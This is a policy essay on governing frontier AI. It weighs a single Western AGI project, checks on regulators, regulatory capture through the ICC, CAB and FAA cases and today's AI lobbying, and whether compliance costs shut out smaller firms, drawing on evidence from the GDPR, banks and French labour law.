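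Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Davidson accept that having only one project would end the race between Western companies. A single project might also extend the West's lead over China, which could leave time for caution. But China might respond by speeding up, so the effect on the international race is uncertain.

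It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer buildings and staff to protect than several companies, but it would be a more valuable target and would probably provoke a greater effort to steal from it. Governments could impose strict security on several companies without merging them.

The effect on power is much less uncertain. Rival developers limit each other's power over customers and governments, and merging them would end that. If the five leading Western developers became one, the HHI for the compute they use would rise from about 2,220 to 10,000. Competition can also weaken a company's ability to say no, as when the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI after Anthropic refused. But with a single project, no independent developer would remain to refuse, or to build a model that outsiders could use to check the project's claims.

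Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising AI development in one project would be a mistake, mainly because of the power it would concentrate. Their conclusion depends on regulation being able to deliver most of the benefits of centralising. Someone who thinks several companies will race to disaster even if regulated could accept all their points about power and still choose one project.

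### What each degree of state power adds

| Degree | Who gains power, and of what kind | Compared with doing nothing | Who can check it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Officials, researchers and the public gain information | Small, because companies still decide | Courts and anyone who reads the reports | Easily |
| Testing | Testers gain information and influence over what counts as safe | Moderate, or large if officials always follow the tester | Other testers, courts | Fairly easily, if there are several testers |
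| Blocking | Officials gain legal authority over products or research | Large | Courts and the legislature, if officials publish their reasons | By repeal, though a company may never regain its lead |
| Single project | Its directors gain ownership, information, legal authority and perhaps force | Very large, because no Western rival remains | Other branches of government, if they have access | Perhaps not |

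Blocking a model's release leaves the company's staff with exclusive access to it, while blocking the training run avoids this because the model never exists. But officials then have to decide before anyone can test the model, so they rely more on forecasts, and courts will find their decision harder to review.

### Safeguards on the regulator

A narrow mandate stops officials from using a safety power for other purposes, such as demanding that a company drop its limits on surveillance. Amodei would confine the power to block releases to his four risks and add protection against political favouritism. But the fourth risk, the automation of AI research, is quite broad. Almost any model that writes good code can contribute to it, so a hostile official could find a reason to block most frontier models.

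Judicial review protects companies and the public from arbitrary decisions, because officials have to give reasons that will stand up in court. Amodei's request for a defined administrative process has the same aim. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own, so that officials cannot out-argue them. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a company can lose months of sales before it wins its case.

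Requiring legislative consent prevents the executive from extending its own powers. Congress could, for example, let an agency block a model for 60 days but require a vote to extend the block. The history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggests that such votes should not depend on one specialised committee, because its members may come to share the agency's aims.

An expiry date is meant to prevent an emergency power from outlasting the emergency. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Expiry dates work only if legislators are willing to let a law lapse. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's accident liability for ten years to help the industry get started. Congress has since extended the law repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

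Separating the testers from the people who decide makes it harder for an agency to choose evidence that suits a decision it has already made. The testers would need their own access to models and the right to publish their findings when officials overruled them. Their independence would also need protection from the president. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed removal only for cause.

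The AEC's history also suggests that the agency regulating an industry should not be the one promoting it. The FAA, Amodei's model, had a duty to promote aviation until Congress removed that duty in 1996. Warner's bill would have placed the AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow.

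## Whether regulators come to serve the companies they regulate

An AI regulator that has a narrow mandate and answers to the courts could still end up serving the companies it oversees. This is called regulatory capture, and it happens when an industry steers its regulator toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. Capture can leave power more concentrated than having no regulator at all, because companies that control an agency can use its legal authority against their competitors.

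### Why four firms can beat 100 million consumers

Suppose a rule raises prices so that $100 million moves from 100 million consumers to four firms. Each consumer loses $1 and each firm gains $25 million. The firms will hire lobbyists to get the rule, but a consumer has little reason even to find out that it exists.

The consumers could pool their money. If a campaign against the rule costs $10 million, each would need to give only 10 cents to save $1. But someone who gives nothing saves the same dollar if the campaign succeeds, and one person's 10 cents will hardly affect whether it does. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often stay unorganised for this reason. Small groups have less trouble. One of the four firms could pay for a $10 million campaign alone and still come out $15 million ahead.

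George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give companies subsidies, keep out newcomers, restrict rival products and legalize price-fixing. Politicians get votes and money in return. As evidence, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks.

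His colleague Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that politicians also lose votes when prices rise, so they rarely give an industry everything it wants. The theory also does not easily explain laws that passed despite industry opposition, such as the American car safety law of 1966. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought such laws depended on campaigners like Ralph Nader, who could draw enough attention to a danger for voters to care.

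AI safety rules may instead impose large costs on a few developers while spreading small benefits across many people. A rule that costs four developers $25 million each and saves 100 million people $1 each gives the developers a strong reason to fight it. Stigler's theory therefore predicts weak safety laws at least as readily as laws that protect the leading companies from competition.

### Information, careers and a shared outlook

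Companies can influence a regulator without paying anyone, by providing expertise it lacks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from experts, who often work for the dominant technology companies. An AI regulator might have to ask developers which tests are feasible, and even an honest engineer could easily give an answer that suits the company.

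Movement between government and industry jobs can also lead regulators to favor the companies they regulate. An official who hopes to work in the industry may avoid offending it, and a former official can sell connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that their clients had been paying for access as well as expertise.

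But the prospect of a job could also make an official tougher. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets, and many of its lawyers later join firms that defend the companies it sues. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who went on to those firms had generally been tougher than their colleagues, as measured by penalties, criminal charges and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. Law firms may want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win. However, the study found some signs of softness among lawyers in the SEC's Washington office. It also covered only cases that the SEC brought, so it would have missed any that a lawyer dropped early as a favour to a future employer.

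Patent examiners seem to behave differently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be lower in quality. These were mainly law firms that file applications for clients, so in both studies the officials tended to join the kind of firm they had faced in their work. The results may differ because an SEC lawyer can impress such a firm by winning a hard case, whereas an examiner can please one by approving its applications. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic, as Karpf fears, would also be judging the work of a possible employer.

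Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture and suggests that officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or know socially. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for signs of it, such as descriptions of the public interest that came from the industry, in six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. This influence is hard to prove, since a senator may repeat a company's argument simply because it is good.

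### A test for capture

*Law Proofing the Future* quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó under which capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company that persuaded a regulator to correct a mistake. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should:

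1. give an account of the public interest that others can dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry acted with the intention of causing this, and plausibly did cause it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency.

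### The railroads and their commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 after years of complaints from farmers and merchants. Railroads often charged more for a short journey where they had no competition than for a longer one where they did, and they gave secret rebates to large customers. The new law required reasonable rates and restricted these practices. It also banned pools, agreements among competing railroads to divide traffic or revenue.

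The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had been the most important supporters of federal regulation, because their pools kept collapsing when members cheated and they wanted the government to keep prices up. Some railroad men certainly saw advantages in the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to press for its abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for control while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

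Other historians disputed Kolko's account. Edward Purcell (1967) found that many kinds of businessmen had sought the law, often to protect themselves from the railroads. Robert Harbeson (1967) objected that stable rates without discrimination could benefit the public as well as the railroads. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) described the ICC refusing rate increases before the First World War, which left the railroads short of money to invest.

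The law of 1887 does not meet the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. If the public interest lay in fair rates, the law moved policy toward it, and it banned pools, which the railroads wanted.

The case that the ICC was captured is much stronger after 1935, when Congress gave it control over trucking. The railroads had lobbied for controls on trucks. New trucking companies had to show that the public needed their service, and existing carriers could object. In the 1950s, courts ruled that the controls did not apply to fresh and frozen poultry, and the price of trucking it fell by about a third. Supporters of the 1935 law had argued that unlimited competition was ruining carriers during the Depression, but that could hardly justify the controls twenty years later. Congress removed most of the controls in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995.

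The railroads used regulation against a rival industry, and other groups could try the same with AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that an AI regulator would face pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. This would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, since these groups are not the regulated industry, but it could still harm the public.

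### The airline regulator that helped to end its own controls

The airlines lobbied for federal regulation in the 1930s, and Congress passed it in 1938. The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airline could fly each route and what it could charge. It licensed the sixteen main airlines that already existed and admitted no new companies to that group for the next forty years, although it received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974.

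The CAB did not control flights within a single state, so California offered a comparison. In the mid-1970s, flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about half as much as an interstate flight of the same length. Interstate airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often and serving better meals, which used up much of the extra revenue from higher fares.

This case meets all three parts of the test. Travellers had an interest in cheap flights, the CAB kept fares high and kept new airlines out, and the existing airlines had sought the system and opposed applications to join it.

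Even so, the system ended against the wishes of most large airlines. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the California fares in hearings in 1975. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the CAB. Kahn let airlines cut fares and enter new routes, and helped persuade Congress to pass the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The CAB closed at the end of 1984.

Stigler's theory does not explain this well, because millions of travellers who each had a little to gain defeated a few companies with a lot to lose. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), give much of the credit to economists, who largely agreed about the problem, and to politicians who found cheaper flights were a popular cause. The president's power to appoint the chairman also mattered because it let someone from outside the industry take over the agency, though a president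 could also use it to install an industry ally.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for regulating AI, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX.

The plane had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it much more powerful, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

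Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change. It wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required it.

Some of the evidence on the FAA's oversight of Boeing looks like capture. The public interest in safe aircraft is not in dispute. On the second part of the test, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate, and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Boeing had also lobbied to delegate more checks to manufacturers, and Congress did so a few weeks before the first crash.

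But Boeing also admitted in 2021, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilots would not have needed to deceive a regulator that simply did what Boeing wanted. The FAA's dependence on Boeing for information made the fraud easier. AI developers would have a similar advantage over an agency that relied on them to test their own models.

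Carpenter and Moss would probably call the FAA a case of weak capture. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, and few people think they would have done better without the FAA. Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes in 2020 by tightening the rules on delegation.

### What AI companies spend and how they use it

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts about what they had seen. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, an American research organisation. The table lists the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

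| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
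| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that favoured some goals over others. The figures show how many experts thought of each channel, and are only weak evidence of how well each one works.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in news coverage of major AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. One of the most common methods was evading laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in contentious ways. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily steered a regulator, so the count is probably too high by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

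AI companies and their investors now also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the start of 2026. It favours light national rules that would override state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. Meta was planning to spend about $65 million of its own, mainly on state elections.

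Less money goes to direct lobbying. Disclosures filed in early 2026 show that Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, though on many subjects besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

These sums are small for companies of this size. At their August 2026 revenue rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in the equivalent of Leading the Future's $125 million in about ten and a half hours. The spending shows that companies are trying to influence policy, which is only part of what is needed to show capture.

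### Sacks's charge against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". In August 2026 Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval, which he said would help China.

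Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November, when Amodei published his five principles for legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also objected to a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations because the leading models use about $10^{27}$, a hundred times as many.

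Amodei had already answered much of this in August. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending. Under Amodei's June proposal, for instance, a start-up could train a model above $10^{25}$ operations without being covered, as long as it stayed below the limits on AI revenue and research spending. Sacks's worry about the future is harder to dismiss, because a fixed threshold will cover more start-ups as they grow and computing gets cheaper. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned in October that a bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon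 Valley".

Safety advocates instead reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when people can download and alter them. That would justify covering more companies, but it would also make Sacks's point about costs more important.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in a post on 7 December that he had personally drafted alternatives to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024 and had telephoned the governor about it. The post also said that Anthropic had supported bills stronger than California's SB 53 in several other states, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Critics asked why the head of a private company was designing American law.

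The bill that Sacks attacked in October had leaked after Anthropic gave it to a few congressional offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that some of those offices had asked for the bill, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text. He also admitted that the bill would have overridden state laws too broadly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Sacks does, also thought the terms were bad, and in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) he was alarmed that Anthropic would offer such a text as a starting point for negotiation.

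These episodes are good evidence that the industry acted, but the evidence of its intent is mixed. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want a weak federal law that overrode the states and protected it from lawsuits. The leaked bill would have partly achieved the first of these aims. But in his November essay, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei proposes letting states go further than the federal law in most areas and letting companies be sued even if they comply with it. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, though that is the company's own assessment. Anthropic's request for an antitrust exemption gives more reason for suspicion, because an exemption could let the leading companies stop competing.

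The second part of the test is the hardest for Sacks to meet because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so no federal policy has yet moved away from the public interest. He is predicting capture, which the CAB shows can happen. He could support his prediction by identifying the clauses that would protect Anthropic and showing that the same safety could be achieved without them. Noah (2026) takes the warning seriously without giving up on a law, accepting in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but not wanting Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

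### Capture by blocking rules

Carpenter calls it corrosive capture when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors. The lobbying over California's SB 1047 may be an example. Amodei says every large AI company strongly disliked the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and the legislators largely agreed. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the weakened bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

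The test needs as much care here as it does with Anthropic. The companies wanted the bill to fail and acted against it. But Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size rather than the danger of their use, and some independent researchers also thought it was a bad bill. Anyone who calls the veto regulatory capture has to show that the bill would have served the public.

When companies use rules to keep competitors out, as happened at the CAB, they end up with more power than they would have in an unregulated market. In corrosive capture, companies weaken or block a rule and keep the power they already had, although a weak law may reassure people enough to prevent a stronger one. Closing a captured agency helps only with the first problem, because an AI industry that had blocked every safety law would have no agency to close.

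Sacks's preferred alternative is to make companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Juries and judges in many separate cases would be harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But companies can also lobby for limits on liability, and a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late in a catastrophe. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

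Wei and colleagues instead propose making regulators less dependent on the industry through more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter ethics rules and better access for outside groups. An agency with its own experts and a secure budget would be harder for AI companies to mislead or deprive of funding. It would also be harder for Congress to control, because legislators often use an agency's budget to restrain it.

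## Whether compliance costs shut out smaller firms

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs could be right even if no company has captured its regulator. Honest officials can write a rule for good reasons that still hurts small companies more than large ones. The rule then gives large companies an advantage, called a compliance-cost moat. The size of this advantage depends mainly on how much of the compliance cost is the same regardless of company size.

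### Fixed costs and thresholds

Suppose a rule costs every company $F$ dollars a year, because each one needs the same audit, safety staff and reports. For a company with revenue $R$, the rule takes a share of

$$\frac{F}{R}.$$

If complying with a rule costs any company $5 million, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 10 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.01 percent. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the cost equals all of the small company's profit and a thousandth of the large one's.

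Some compliance costs grow with the business. A company that must test every model it releases will pay more if it releases more of them. If these costs take a constant share $v$ of revenue, a company with fixed compliance costs $F$ and revenue $R$ spends a total share of $F/R + v$. Only the first term favours large companies, because it shrinks as revenue grows. A rule that cost every company 2 percent of revenue would be expensive, but it would not protect large companies from smaller competitors.

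Legislators can remove the burden on small companies by exempting them, as California and New York do for most duties when a developer's revenue is $500 million or less. But an exemption can discourage companies from growing just past the threshold. A company that crosses $500 million immediately takes on a compliance cost of $5 million, or 1 percent of its revenue. If its profit margin is 10 percent, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover that cost, so it would earn more by staying just below the threshold than by growing to $540 million. In general, with a compliance cost of $F$ and a profit margin of $m$, the range of revenue worth avoiding is $F/m$ wide.

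That range matters less in an industry growing as fast as AI. OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled their combined revenue rate in the first eight months of 2026, and a company growing that fast would go from $500 million to $550 million in about three weeks. It would still pay a share of its revenue in compliance costs a hundred times larger than a $50 billion competitor's.

### Websites and apps after the GDPR

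The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some of the best evidence on how a costly rule changes a digital market. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare the market just before and after that date.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Most websites rely on outside companies, called vendors, to show advertisements, host videos or count visitors. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so the researchers could detect the vendors by loading the sites with software that made them appear to be browsing from France.

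Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of about 15 percent. The HHI for vendors rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171, which is like going from 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. Google's share of links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Concentration fell among vendors other than Google and Facebook.

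Google and Facebook gained market share but still lost customers, because websites were cutting vendors of every size. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration across the whole market had returned to about their old levels, although advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated.

Johnson and colleagues trust their one-week figures more than the later ones. They had no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach, and vendor use had been growing before the law took effect, so it could return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators also imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their earlier practices.

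The study measured what the vendors' customers did, not what the law cost the vendors, so the $F/R$ formula does not fully explain this result. Websites may prefer a large vendor because it has a better product or seems legally safer. A small company can therefore lose business because of a rule that costs it nothing to comply with. An exemption would not help, and it might do harm if customers took it as a sign that nobody had checked the company's work.

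The effect on website visits lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined 6,387 sites and found that weekly visits fell on average by about 5 percent after three months and 10 percent after eighteen, though nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits. The smallest sites were among those that lost most. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that traffic was still more concentrated eighteen months after the law than before it, though less concentrated than in the first nine months.

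Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and cut launches of new apps by 47.2 percent. The apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss probably mattered little. The drop in launches mattered more because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

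In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue that Google removed many of those apps itself. It had announced in December 2017 that apps must meet newer technical standards, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, well before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store barely changed that spring, and Europe supplied less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had caused a third of the Play Store's apps to disappear.

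This criticism seriously weakens the figure for apps that disappeared. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also roughly halved, and Google's clean-up cannot explain that. But the number had started to fall on both stores before the deadline. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app market may have been maturing. Under either explanation, the fall does not show that large developers gained at the expense of small ones, because Janßen and colleagues mainly counted apps and their users rather than measuring the size of the companies behind them.

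### Which size of company pays most

American data show that the smallest companies do not always bear the heaviest compliance burden, as they would if all compliance costs were fixed and every company had to pay them. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses government records of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. It calculates how much of each job involved complying with regulations, and from that the share of its wage bill each company spent on compliance.

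The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at companies with about 500 employees, where it was on average 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest. Exemptions seem to protect small companies, while the largest save money by giving the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that inspectors treated companies differently by size.

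These figures cover only existing companies, so they would miss any start-up that gave up before opening because the rules looked too expensive. They also leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and most payments to outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies may rely more. The study is therefore better evidence about growing companies than about those trying to enter a market.

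The effect of a size threshold is clearer in French labour law. A company with 50 employees must set up a works council, which represents staff, and a health and safety committee, among other duties. French tax returns show far more companies with 49 employees than with 50. From this pattern, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour above the threshold and reduced French output by 3.4 percent. Workers lost the most, while small companies gained because they escaped the rules and could pay lower wages as larger employers hired less.

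Many of the companies that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted workers from payroll records, which are harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that reported fewer workers than they had rose from about 50 percent below the threshold to 70 percent above it. Works councils also became much more common when a company's declared size passed 49. Companies were avoiding the duties by misreporting their size, so the estimate of the rules' cost is probably too high because it assumes that companies complied.

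An AI developer would find it hard to hide $500 million of revenue from its auditors. It could more easily understate how much computing it used to train a model, perhaps by treating one long training run as several projects. A regulator that relied on a computing threshold would need records from the cloud companies as well as the developer's own figures.

Small banks come closest to the simple $F/R$ pattern. Community banks, which mostly lend locally, have long complained about federal rules, especially since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened them. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) analysed a survey of 469 banks and found that in 2014, banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of their non-interest expenses. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

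Those numbers also show that much of the cost was not fixed. They imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the expenses of the smallest and spent about 11 times as much on compliance. If the whole cost had been fixed, compliance would have made up only about 0.3 percent of the larger banks' expenses. Supervisors' ratings gave no sign that the larger banks saved money by managing their risks less well.

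*Too Small to Scale*, by Siems and Ross, reports that the gap persisted in surveys from 2015 to 2024. The smallest quarter of community banks spent 11 to 15.5 percent of their payroll on compliance, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the largest quarter. The banks estimated these costs themselves and had a reason to exaggerate them. The surveys also began after Dodd-Frank, so they cannot show how much of the gap the law created.

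More than 100 new banks used to open in a typical year, but after the 2008 financial crisis the number fell to less than one. Low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable, and Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks*, estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without the new rules that many people blamed. People could similarly blame regulation for a shortage of small AI firms, even though few companies can afford to train a frontier model whether or not anyone regulates them.

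### What compliance might cost an AI developer

Official estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act mainly concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check that it complied. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system could spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a scholarly estimate of up to €400,000 for some kinds of system.

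A cost of €400,000 is a fifth of a year's spending for a start-up with an annual budget of €2 million. That is a serious burden, but it falls on companies that use AI for sensitive decisions, whether or not they train models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that developers will automate much of the work because human experts won't be able to keep up. If the automation succeeds, the fixed cost could fall sharply for companies of every size.

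Estimates for American state laws are weaker still. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) asked four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a Californian bill on automated decisions, and arrived at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* tried the same method on other rules, and the models' estimates were much higher than the official projections. The post also calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". AB 1018 would cover ordinary businesses, so its cost is a poor guide to that of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, for which no comparable official figure seems to exist.

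Without a reliable estimate of compliance costs, a useful question is how large they would have to be to matter. The $5 million in the earlier example would pay for perhaps a dozen specialists and an outside audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the estimated training costs of OpenAI's earlier models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the approximate cost of a training run at California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The last row uses Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

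| Yardstick | Amount | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 238% |
| Training GPT-4 | $41 million | 12% |
| Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations | about $100 million | 5% |
| Revenue at the state laws' threshold | $500 million | 1% |
| A year of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | about $40 billion | 0.01% |

Compliance costs on this scale might have stopped GPT-3, but they would hardly affect a company that can train a frontier model today. Even if compliance cost ten times the estimate, Anthropic would spend as much on computing in half a day. Training costs are a far higher barrier than compliance costs, and they would remain even if Congress repealed every AI law.

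Delay could cost a new developer much more than paperwork would. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and has nothing on sale yet. If officials take 45 days to examine its first model, the start-up spends $30 million while it waits, six times the assumed annual cost of compliance. An established company waits too, but it keeps selling its older models. So a law that requires advance approval, as Amodei proposes, could protect established companies from new competitors much more than a disclosure law like SB 53 would, even if the tests were free.

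Governments can shift some of these costs. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI regulator could do the same, or charge a share of revenue. A fee of 0.01 percent would raise $5 million from a company with $50 billion in revenue and $5,000 from one with $50 million. Large companies would then pay for most of the testing, though they might use that to argue for more influence over it. The regulator could also examine a company's first model ahead of other models.

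### Who the rules catch

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of SB 53's duties depend on a developer's revenue. A start-up with billions from investors and no product would escape them, even though its model could be as dangerous as any other. Amodei's June proposal would close that gap by also counting spending on AI research.

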